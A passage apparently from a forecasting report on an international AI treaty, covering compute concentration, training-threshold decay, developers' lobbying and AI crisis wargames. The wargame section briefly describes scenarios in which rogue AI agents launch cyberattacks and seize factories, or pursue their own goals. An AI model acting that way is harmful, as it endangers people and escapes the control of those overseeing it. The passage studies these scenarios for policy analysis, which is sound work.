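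The forecast is much steadier for models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far, with a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This is largely because the forecast assumes that the largest run, and the models just below it, will always take similar shares of all training compute. Under those assumptions, the number of such models doesn't grow when total compute does.

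### How concentrated is the compute?

Counting actors gives a company with a million chips the same weight as one with 20,000. The *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*, which competition authorities use to study markets, takes size into account. It is the sum of the squares of each actor's share of the chips. If *n* actors have equal shares, the index is 1/*n*, so dividing 1 by the index gives an "effective number" of equal actors.

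Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of H100s. OpenAI had about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta 1 million and xAI (now SpaceXAI) 0.62 million. Their shares of the combined total are 28%, 26%, 19%, 16% and 10%, which gives:

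*0.28² + 0.26² + 0.19² + 0.16² + 0.10² ≈ 0.22*

The effective number of actors is about 4.5, close to the maximum of 5, so none of the five dominates the others. However, the calculation leaves out everyone else. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, of which the five together used about 30%.

For treaties, ownership by country is more relevant. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The owners of the remaining 24% include other American companies, but the split by country is unknown, so the index can only be given as a range.

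| What the index measures | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used by the five American developers | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| Compute owned, by country, if the other 24% is spread over many countries | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| Compute owned, by country, if the other 24% is American | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| Chips shipped in the last quarter of 2025, by seller | 0.48 | 2.1 |

The last row uses the figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, where Nvidia has 65.5% of the total and Google most of the rest.

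A high index means inspectors have fewer owners to deal with, but it does little to predict whether those owners will agree. Two equal rivals would produce an index of 0.5. If one then pulled far ahead, the index would rise towards 1, and the leader would have less reason to bargain.

The number of large models has been rising while ownership of compute has become more concentrated. The five American companies' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, and China's share fell. Total compute is growing so fast that even actors with a shrinking share can carry out more large runs. Foreign policy experts who disagree about whether a few actors will keep control of frontier AI may be thinking of different trends.

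A small share of computing capacity may do little to limit a developer, as China shows. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. If Colossus 2 has the equivalent of at least 700,000 H100s, Horinger has about 49,000. At 30% utilisation, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 40 days, though Huawei's chips may run slower in practice than their rated speed.

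### Why a fixed threshold decays

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years:

*compute needed = original compute / rᵗ*

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 10²⁵ / 27, or about 4 × 10²³, three years later. A law that applied only above 10²⁵ FLOP would not cover the later training run.

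The rate is uncertain. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold. After three years, the compute needed would be 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the slowest of these rates and 7 × 10²² at the fastest, a 25-fold difference, so nobody choosing a threshold today can know what it will permit in 2029.

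A fixed threshold also covers more and more models as developers buy more chips. Regulators can therefore have too many models to supervise and still miss some dangerous ones. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, a threshold the European Commission describes as "currently under review". *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

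A threshold that moves with the largest model would keep the number of supervised models steadier. But it could not serve as a treaty ceiling, because it would rise whenever somebody trained a larger model.

### Whom MIRI's draft agreement would cover

The most detailed draft of a training limit, which Finke analysed, comes from MIRI, an organisation that argues AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Anyone with more computing power in one place than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. At 30% utilisation, 16 H100s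 would take more than three years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

All 33 models on Epoch AI's list used at least ten times the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so all 12 developers would have to stop training models of that size. They could keep running the models they already have. The draft would also stop projects well behind the frontier. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* considers national models for Brazil and Mexico that would each use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. The largest Thomson model, at 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, would need approval as a new model. If inspectors instead classified the same amount of compute as further training of an existing model, it would be illegal, because the draft limits such training to 10²³ FLOP.

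Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and because algorithms will improve before any treaty takes effect. They would also restrict research on better algorithms, which would keep the threshold useful for longer if governments could enforce the restriction. Other drafts are far more permissive. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), four would make training illegal above a set level, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, only two models would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026.

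The compute threshold a treaty sets largely determines how many actors it has to control. By the end of 2023, Kumar and Manning's data included 4 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, 19 with more than 10²⁴ and 54 with more than 10²³. A training run at MIRI's limit needs only a few hundred chips, which many universities and medium-sized companies could afford.

The draft deals with this by separating those who decide from those who must comply. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and Scher and colleagues want rule changes to require the agreement of only a few parties. They think an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China agreement without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years. The two governments would therefore have to bring in other countries by offering them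 AI infrastructure or, if necessary, imposing sanctions. If they could, the negotiations would be little affected by whether 12 developers or 200 could train large models. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

### Compute that the counts miss

Denain and Wu point out that, besides the final training runs of named models, companies use compute for experiments, generating synthetic training data, and models they never release. A treaty that counted only final runs would not cover most of this other compute.

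Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate training from inference, because the model's attempts at a task are inference but also part of its training. A treaty would have to state whether the compute used for these attempts counts as training compute. Models can also often solve harder problems after training if they use more compute for inference. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between inference and research, according to Epoch AI. A developer's total available compute is therefore a better measure of what the developer can do than the size of its largest training run.

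A count of large data centres may also miss some capable actors, because training can be spread over many smaller sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that this could weaken limits based on compute.

Ownership figures understate the computing power available to companies that rent chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. China's 5% also excludes smuggled chips and chips its companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses foreign compute unless data centres check who their customers are. The American chip rule of November 2026 may improve records of these checks.

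### Which count changes first

The number of released models is a lagging indicator. A developer has to obtain chips, install them, train the model and release it before anyone can add it to a list, and the list may be months behind. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of their data for that reason. Chip deliveries are the earliest indicator, typically coming weeks or months before the chips are in use. Data centres under construction are also visible early. Epoch AI tracks them through satellite images and building permits, although it covers less than half of the world's AI compute.

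For a treaty led by Washington and Beijing, the most useful early count would be the number of other countries whose developers could train near-frontier models without American or Chinese chips. A model could count as near-frontier if its training run used a tenth as much compute as the largest known run. That threshold is currently 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 11,000 H100s running for 90 days. The count appears to be zero, since all five chip sellers in Voronoi's figures are American or Chinese.

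Advocates of a US–China limit assume that the two governments could make everyone else comply, and cutting off the supply of chips is their strongest means of doing so. If even one or two other governments could do without those chips, advocates should think a two-country limit much less workable. Sceptics who think that too many actors can already train large models should revise their view if there are still no such governments at the end of 2028 and more than 45 models, the low end of Kumar and Manning's forecast, have passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Large runs would then have spread without creating an actor that the two governments could not cut off. Sceptics who think the real obstacle is rivalry between Washington and Beijing have no reason to change their minds because of these numbers.

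## What AI developers' lobbying and public positions reveal

The American companies that train the largest AI models would bear much of the burden of an international limit on training, and their executives have direct access to the government that would negotiate it. In 2026 several of these companies asked for binding rules or slower development. How much these requests should change a forecast depends on what the companies gave up by making them and on what they did when a specific text was up for decision.

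### What each kind of evidence costs a company

A company spends almost nothing on a public statement and can reverse it. Lobbying disclosures show where a company spends money, which is harder to fake than public support, but the sums are small for companies this large. Political spending is larger, and it is riskier because a candidate whom a committee attacks may still be elected to Congress. Anthropic reported about $5.6 million of federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. It has given roughly seven times as much to a political group that wants more oversight of AI.

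A commitment binds a company only if somebody else can enforce it, as with a law or a contract. A company's own policy usually can't be enforced this way. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

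Anthropic's removal of the pledge could mean that the company drops promises when they start to hurt its business, or that it would accept restraint if its rivals were bound too, which a treaty is meant to ensure. Both explanations fit about equally well.

### What the lobbying registers record

Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company with its own lobbyists reports within 20 days of the end of each quarter. It estimates its spending, lists the bills and topics it raised, and names its lobbyists and the parts of government they contacted. It does not have to state its position. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a topic in a filing doesn't show whether the company supports or opposes a provision, and that the spending doesn't show whether the lobbying worked.

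The law also leaves out many ways of influencing policy. Only people who spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying count as lobbyists, so a chief executive who spends less than that can telephone the president without being named in disclosures. The law's definition of lobbying excludes advertising aimed at voters and the lobbying of state governments. Companies may instead use a tax-code definition that includes both but covers fewer contacts with federal officials. Nvidia uses the tax definition, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the lobbying law's, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

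Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported record lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, for a total of $5.79 million. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, but differences in what each company's figure covers would not change the sum of the three. The watchdog may have counted some spending twice by adding filings from outside lobbying firms, whose fees companies normally include in their own reports.

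Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly triple and nearly double what they spent a year earlier, according to Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, when Meta spent $5.1 million (Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023)). Google still regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter. The growth therefore shows that AI developers have built ordinary Washington lobbying operations, which they would probably have done even if no international agreement were coming.

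The European Union's Transparency Register covers lobbying of the Commission, Parliament and Council. Organisations give a yearly spending estimate in broad bands and list the EU laws they are trying to influence. Lobbyists must register to meet commissioners or get a pass to the Parliament, but there is no general legal duty to register. The main penalty is removal from the register. Lobbying of national governments is mostly missing, even though those governments vote on EU laws. Organisations also don't have to state their position on each law, so a forecaster has to look for it in their replies to public consultations.

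### Coding a position on one rule

The registers don't list positions, so a forecaster has to assign them from other documents. Each provision should be scored separately, because a company can support a bill's reporting duty and oppose its fines. A simple scale is +2 for supporting the provision as written, +1 for supporting it with changes that keep its force, 0 for no stated position, −1 for wanting to weaken it, and −2 for opposing it. Each score needs a date, a source document, the speaker's name, and the bill's stage at the time.

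Anthropic's record on transparency laws is easy to code. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company helped pass California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI's record is harder to code. On 9 September 2026 it endorsed four California bills, covering third-party evaluation, audits, biological threats and chatbot protections for children. It had previously lobbied against some of them, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. All four bills get a positive score from the date of the endorsement. Some should get a negative score before it, but news reports don't identify which.

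A developer's preference for federal law also needs careful interpretation. OpenAI used to oppose separate state rules and ask Congress to act instead. Congress was deadlocked, so in practice that position meant no law for the time being.

### From a letter to an accord

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi treated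 the breadth of support as evidence in itself and said it noticeably raised his hopes, although employees of Anthropic and OpenAI risked little by signing once their companies had endorsed the letter.

OpenAI went further on 9 September, when it called for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. It added that "compatible international standards will be necessary", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The proposal supports common rules between countries but doesn't include a limit on training.

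Three days later Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who would get desks, badges and laptops in its offices and almost as much access as its own risk staff. His other two steps, industry coordination and global cooperation, depended on others. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres.

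Altman also said that day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because doing so would be "ill-advised" given concerns about AI safety. This looks like a costly signal, but OpenAI may have given up little, because its finance chief had already told employees in August that 2027 was the earliest date.

Mark Zuckerberg did not join the call. On 15 September he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump and the leaders of Google, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

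He could do so without changing his mind, because the accord requires no slowdown. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but until then each company can choose its own auditor and stop complying when it likes.

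### Money in the 2026 elections

Industry donors financed both sides of the argument over AI rules. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, favours a single, lighter national framework over separate state laws. It is a super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited money but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025 (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026). The opposing group, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, 2026).

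| | Leading the Future's network | Groups for stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on congressional primaries | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
| Spent on general elections, to 20 October | About $8 million | $6.9 million |

These sums come from UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which cites CNBC. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

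Campaign spending was a poor predictor of who would win seats in Congress. In the largest contest, a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law. A committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost 39% to 35%. In November, most of the candidates Leading the Future had backed in competitive races also lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

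The committees' spending is a better guide to what donors want, but it has gaps. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, and he withdrew a further $25 million donation in the month his company called for mandatory rules. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm that does not have to name its donors. And the committees fought over domestic rules, often with advertisements that didn't mention AI, so their spending is almost no evidence of what donors think about a treaty.

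### Why companies might want rules

One explanation is that executives fear what they are building. Ojha argues in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei made the same case when Anthropic was behind, level and ahead. Another explanation is *regulatory capture*, in which regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the leading companies "a cartel by any other name", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Karpf (2026) makes a related criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that the company calling for a slowdown is winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

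Others think the companies are trying to delay regulation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the lobbying was "as much about deterring regulation" as about seeking government support, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

| Motive | On a specific bill, the company would | On a treaty text, it would |
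|---|---|---|
| Fear of the technology | Support strict duties on itself, even when they cost it business | Accept inspectors if rivals accept them too |
| Binding competitors | Support costs that smaller rivals can't carry, and oppose exemptions for them | Support limits that preserve the current ranking |
| Delay | Praise rules in general and resist bills that are close to passing | Call for international standards but back no text |

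Anthropic's position on legislation fits the fear explanation fairly well. In January 2026, Amodei still thought transparency laws were the right place to start (SiliconANGLE (2026)). By June, he wanted mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block unsafe models, which would apply to Anthropic's own products first. Anthropic's decision in February to loosen its unilateral promise is an exception.

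The bills don't fit well with the simplest version of the capture argument, which is that large developers want to crush start-ups. A post written in Anthropic's voice and archived by The Code says that SB 53 exempts companies below a $500 million threshold and that Anthropic objected to a lower threshold in an earlier California bill. OpenAI wants national rules to cover only the few companies with the most powerful models and to exempt open models.

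The argument is stronger for rivals who are nearly level, especially Chinese ones. Anthropic's filing for the third quarter lists export controls in a bill called the AI Overwatch Act. The filing doesn't include the company's position, but Amodei writes in his essay that Anthropic has advocated controls on chips. He has also called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation" (training a model on another model's answers), as Willison reports. An executive who fears authoritarian governments with powerful AI would ask for the same measures, so his support for them doesn't establish his motive. But the measures weaken Chinese developers without requiring Beijing's consent, so they substitute for a treaty rather than help bring one about.

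Requests for antitrust relief also don't show whether companies are sincere about safety or want to act as a cartel, since they would need the same waiver in either case. OpenAI's filing lists protection for competitors who share information, and Amodei wants waivers so that companies can coordinate a slowdown. Lawfare describes a coordinated pause as possibly the industry's most valuable safety measure and also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

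The delay explanation fits OpenAI's earlier conduct, including its lobbying against bills it later endorsed. It fits the company's conduct in September less well, since OpenAI promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acted. It also fits some companies better than others. AI companies had tried to persuade Congress to bar state rules, but in 2025 Amodei opposed a ten-year freeze on such rules and proposed a federal transparency standard, as *In 10 years, all bets are off* recounts.

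The hardest test of these explanations would be a treaty text that limits training, and no government has proposed one. News reports on the three companies' filings mention topics such as children's safety, electricity bills and Trump's order renaming AI, but no international agreement. Most of what companies have told Washington about China weighs against such an agreement. In January 2025 the head of Scale AI, a data company, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

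### Does company support come before government action?

| Company position | Government action | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary safety commitments, July 2023 | The White House says it will pursue legislation; no federal framework by September 2026 | Company first, no law for over three years |
| Anthropic endorses SB 53, 8 September 2025 | California's governor signs it, 29 September 2025 | Company first, by three weeks |
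| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcome a federal order on reviewing models, 2 June 2026 | Trump signs it, 2 June 2026 | Government first |
| OpenAI endorses four California bills, 9 September 2026 | The governor signs two of them, 9 September 2026 | Legislature first |
| Amodei and Altman promise embedded evaluators, 12 September 2026 | White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Companies first, by 17 days |

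AI companies have mostly supported laws late in the process. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only days before the legislature's final vote. The June federal executive order is the least informative case. An earlier draft would have required 90 days of testing, but Trump signed a voluntary version, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Fortune (2026) quotes the companies welcoming the voluntary version, but their reaction doesn't show how they would have treated the mandatory one.

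The accord is the best evidence of companies leading the government, since two of them had promised outside evaluators before the White House asked all six for auditors. But the accord was voluntary and provided for less access than Amodei had offered. Public opinion and the attack on Hugging Face may also have moved both the companies and the White House. In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed rules. DuPont's support for limits on CFCs in 1986 was more useful to forecasters because it came before formal negotiations opened and concerned the treaty itself.

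A forecaster should therefore barely change her estimate when a company makes a general call for international standards. She should change it much more if the company signs an offer to admit foreign inspectors once its rivals admit them too.

### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers have made safety promises too. Zhipu AI, a Beijing company, signed the same voluntary commitments as OpenAI and Anthropic at the Seoul summit in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of commitments organised by a state-backed industry association.

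Chinese developers' public statements are harder to interpret than American ones. China has no public lobbying register, and a company there has strong reasons to repeat official policy and little freedom to campaign against it. Its praise for international cooperation is therefore almost no evidence of what Beijing will sign, and its silence doesn't show opposition.

Chinese academics can speak more freely about foreign companies, but they don't speak for Chinese ones. For example, Fudan University described Anthropic's idea of a coordinated pause as subject to strict limitations, but that is not evidence of whether DeepSeek would join one. A promise from a Chinese company that went beyond official policy, such as giving foreign evaluators access to an unreleased model, would be more informative, partly because the company would almost certainly need the government's permission.

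### Two questions to forecast

*Will Anthropic or OpenAI endorse a federal bill that lets a US agency block the release of an AI model, before any committee of Congress votes on that bill?*

The question covers bills introduced and endorsements made in 2027 (UTC). The company must name the bill and support the blocking power as written, in a statement on its own website or a letter to Congress. Executives' personal posts, general support for a "federal framework" and support that depends on amendments do not count. The endorsement must come before the day of the committee vote. If nobody introduces such a bill, the question is annulled. A yes would be evidence that companies can lead on binding rules, and there is little such evidence so far.

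*Will Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI or xAI name an international agreement on AI in a US lobbying report for 2027?*

The question resolves on 31 January 2028, after the fourth-quarter reports are due, and uses only the companies' own filings. The description of lobbying issues must mention a treaty, another agreement between governments on AI, or an official AI dialogue with another country. Export controls and trade agreements do not count, even if they cover AI chips. A yes would suggest that an agreement had become concrete enough for a company to lobby on it. It would not show the company's position, which readers would need to look for in a letter or consultation response on the same text.

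## Crisis games as evidence about how states would behave

Lobbying and public statements show what companies want in ordinary times, but governments might decide on an AI treaty during an emergency. No government has yet faced a disaster caused by advanced AI, so researchers simulate one in a game and watch how the players respond. By late 2026, serving American officials, members of Congress and AI companies had all taken part in such games.

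### What different games can show

In a *wargame*, players on opposing sides make choices in an invented conflict, and each choice changes the situation the others face. Wargames are good at revealing possible moves. The economist Thomas Schelling, who ran crisis games for American officials in the early 1960s, pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent can think of some of those things, but a government may never want to make the moves that a player thinks of.

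A *tabletop exercise* is a game in which people play governments or companies in an invented crisis, usually by talking it through. Organisers may script the events and leave out the opposing side. Notes from the exercise show how players reason, including which facts they ask for and why they reject an option.

In an *experimental game*, organisers run the same game with many teams but change one fact for a randomly chosen group of them. The average difference between the two groups estimates the effect of that change. Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues used this method with 580 players to study how cyber weapons aimed at nuclear command systems affect a crisis. Because teammates influence one another, the relevant sample size is the number of teams rather than the number of players.

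### How an AI crisis exercise runs

RAND, an American research organisation, has run the largest published series of AI games and publishes its reports on them under the title *Infinite Potential*. One report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Other AI games have opposing teams, which adds two steps that RAND's format lacks.

1. Organisers assign roles. RAND's ten to 16 players act as the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They represent their department's interests but need not imitate whoever holds the post.
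2. An expert briefs the players on the starting facts. In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it.
3. Players discuss the options that their fictional staff have prepared, then recommend a response. In games with opposing teams, each team chooses its moves in private, so a government can promise restraint and secretly keep training.
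4. An umpire rules on what happens next. RAND uses a script instead. Its second turn begins a week later with the news that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are taking over factories.
5. In the debrief, players reconsider their early choices. Some groups also work backwards to what might have prevented the crisis.

The exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation. Games based on *AI 2027*, a 2025 story about AI systems that automate AI research, can take more than six hours. In those games, someone also plays the AI systems, which may have their own goals.

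### When players wanted a deal with China

The Robot Insurgency players' view of China depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, players considered it an act of war that might require pre-empting China around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted China in a broad coalition. If an AI agent had gone rogue, they thought the United States would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks. Smith and colleagues note that players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, so uncertainty about the attacker could delay all of them.

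*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a different division among players in six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players learned that China was spending $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it already. Players who stressed safety risks leaned towards an entente with China, even if it meant giving up some American advantage. Players who worried more about falling behind wanted to slow China down or speed up American development.

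RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario produced the most hostile reactions. In the scenario, a new Chinese AI system starts repairing software flaws that American spies had relied on, and cyberattacks then hit the United States and Taiwan. Many players in the six sessions argued for sabotaging the system or using their remaining access before they lost it, and some suggested trying to steal the model, according to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a commentator's account of RAND's report.

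Nobody played China in these games, so they could not end in an agreement and showed only what one government's advisers might recommend. Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies, does allow agreements. Facilitators who ran 43 games over four years reported that players repeatedly reached international agreements and then struggled to make them hold. They also thought that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between rivals. These findings draw on the facilitators' experience, which is a weak basis for estimating how often players reached a deal.

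| Game | Runs | Who plays China | What players wanted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Nobody | Cooperation with China if an AI agent or terrorists were to blame |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Nobody | An entente, among those who stressed safety risks |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | Nobody | Sabotage or espionage, in many cases |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | A team | Agreements, which were hard to sustain |

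Two RAND reports titled *Infinite Potential*, one on losing control of AI and one on economic disruption, each cover 26 games. Both include a scenario called Business and Civil Society, so the two totals probably overlap and can't simply be added. Players in the economic games found no easy answer to competition with China. They thought that adopting AI quickly could worsen unrest at home and that slowing down could cause the United States to lose its position abroad.

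### From the players to the government

A forecaster who treats a game as evidence about governments has to assume that the players think much as real decision makers would, that the scenario gives them a real choice, that the umpire's opinions do not determine the outcome, and that people behave much the same with nothing at stake as they would in a real crisis.

RAND's players were closer to government than those in most crisis games. They included serving political appointees, civil servants and military officers, as well as former deputy secretaries. But the mix varied greatly between runs. By Smith and colleagues' count, all 11 players in the fourth run were current or former officials, compared with one of 12 in the third, where nine were junior analysts. Across all four runs, 17 of the 50 players had government experience. If the third and fourth groups had reached different conclusions,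 nobody could tell whether experience or chance was the cause.

In July 2026, two US House committees held a closed crisis game led by the Republican Michael McCaul. Kommersant's *США испугались китайского интеллекта* (2026) describes the scenario, set in the summer of 2027, in which China uses advanced AI to attack American ports, railways and airports during a confrontation over Taiwan. The lawmakers had to decide which networks to protect first and whether moving troops would deter China or provoke it. Their reactions deserve attention because they are real legislators, but the reported decisions were about defence, so we can't tell from them whether the same people would support a treaty.

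AI companies also rehearse disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, citing Axios, reports that they have considered how to educate Congress after a major incident. The planners apparently expect that Congress would try to slow or stop AI development but would have difficulty doing so. The participants in these exercises would hold the same jobs in a real crisis, but the companies keep the results private.

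Public accounts of these games do not mention any Chinese officials playing their own government, which seriously limits the games' value for forecasting a US–China agreement. An American playing Xi Jinping shows how Americans expect him to act, and an agreement between two teams of Americans is even weaker evidence of what Beijing would do.

The scenario also has a large influence on the results. Robot Insurgency and Cyber Surprise use the same format and the same American roles, and in both the players must respond to cyberattacks before anyone can confidently attribute them. In one, the attacks are later attributed to runaway software, which makes China a possible partner. In the other, the evidence points towards Beijing without proving its guilt. Someone who read only one of the reports could conclude that officials would cooperate in an AI crisis, or that they would escalate, depending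 on which one it was. In seven further games, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on societal warfare, the scenario has China stirring up unrest and then attacking AI infrastructure. The report's recommendations concern cooperation with allies, as one would expect from that scenario.

Organisers choose scenarios to suit their purpose. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) also calls for diplomatic channels with China, so the proposal doesn't imply opposition to talks. But players in such an exercise would spend their time choosing between forms of intervention, so if they proposed few treaties, that would be weak evidence that states would do the same.

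The *AI 2027* games show how much organisers can decide before play begins. In one version, the American government is unusually competent and worried about AI, and leads an international agreement to pause. In another, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government has those qualities and regards both human extinction and American dominance as unacceptable. These versions can help explore what a worried government could achieve, but they provide no evidence that either government will become worried.

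An umpire's beliefs matter most when players try something new. Suppose the American team offers to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. The umpire must decide, often within minutes, whether the inspectors would catch a hidden training run. If she says yes, the deal holds and the players conclude that verification works, but with a more sceptical umpire the cheating would succeed and the same players would conclude the opposite. RAND's fixed script avoids this problem, but its second turn is the same whatever the players choose in the first, so even a brilliant offer to Beijing would have no effect.

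Because the stakes for players are low, crisis games may exaggerate either aggression or cooperation. A player can recommend sabotage without having to explain a war to the public, or propose inspections without having to win over the Senate or the companies under inspection. For treaties, the exaggeration of cooperation may be larger, because much of the difficulty lies in domestic politics that a two-hour crisis meeting leaves out.

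### Cold War games and what happened next

Political scientists have used games partly because real cases are scarce. In 2022 Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Schneider argued that wargames are well suited to studying how small groups make decisions when records of real decisions are secret or do not exist. Some Cold War games can also be compared with later events.

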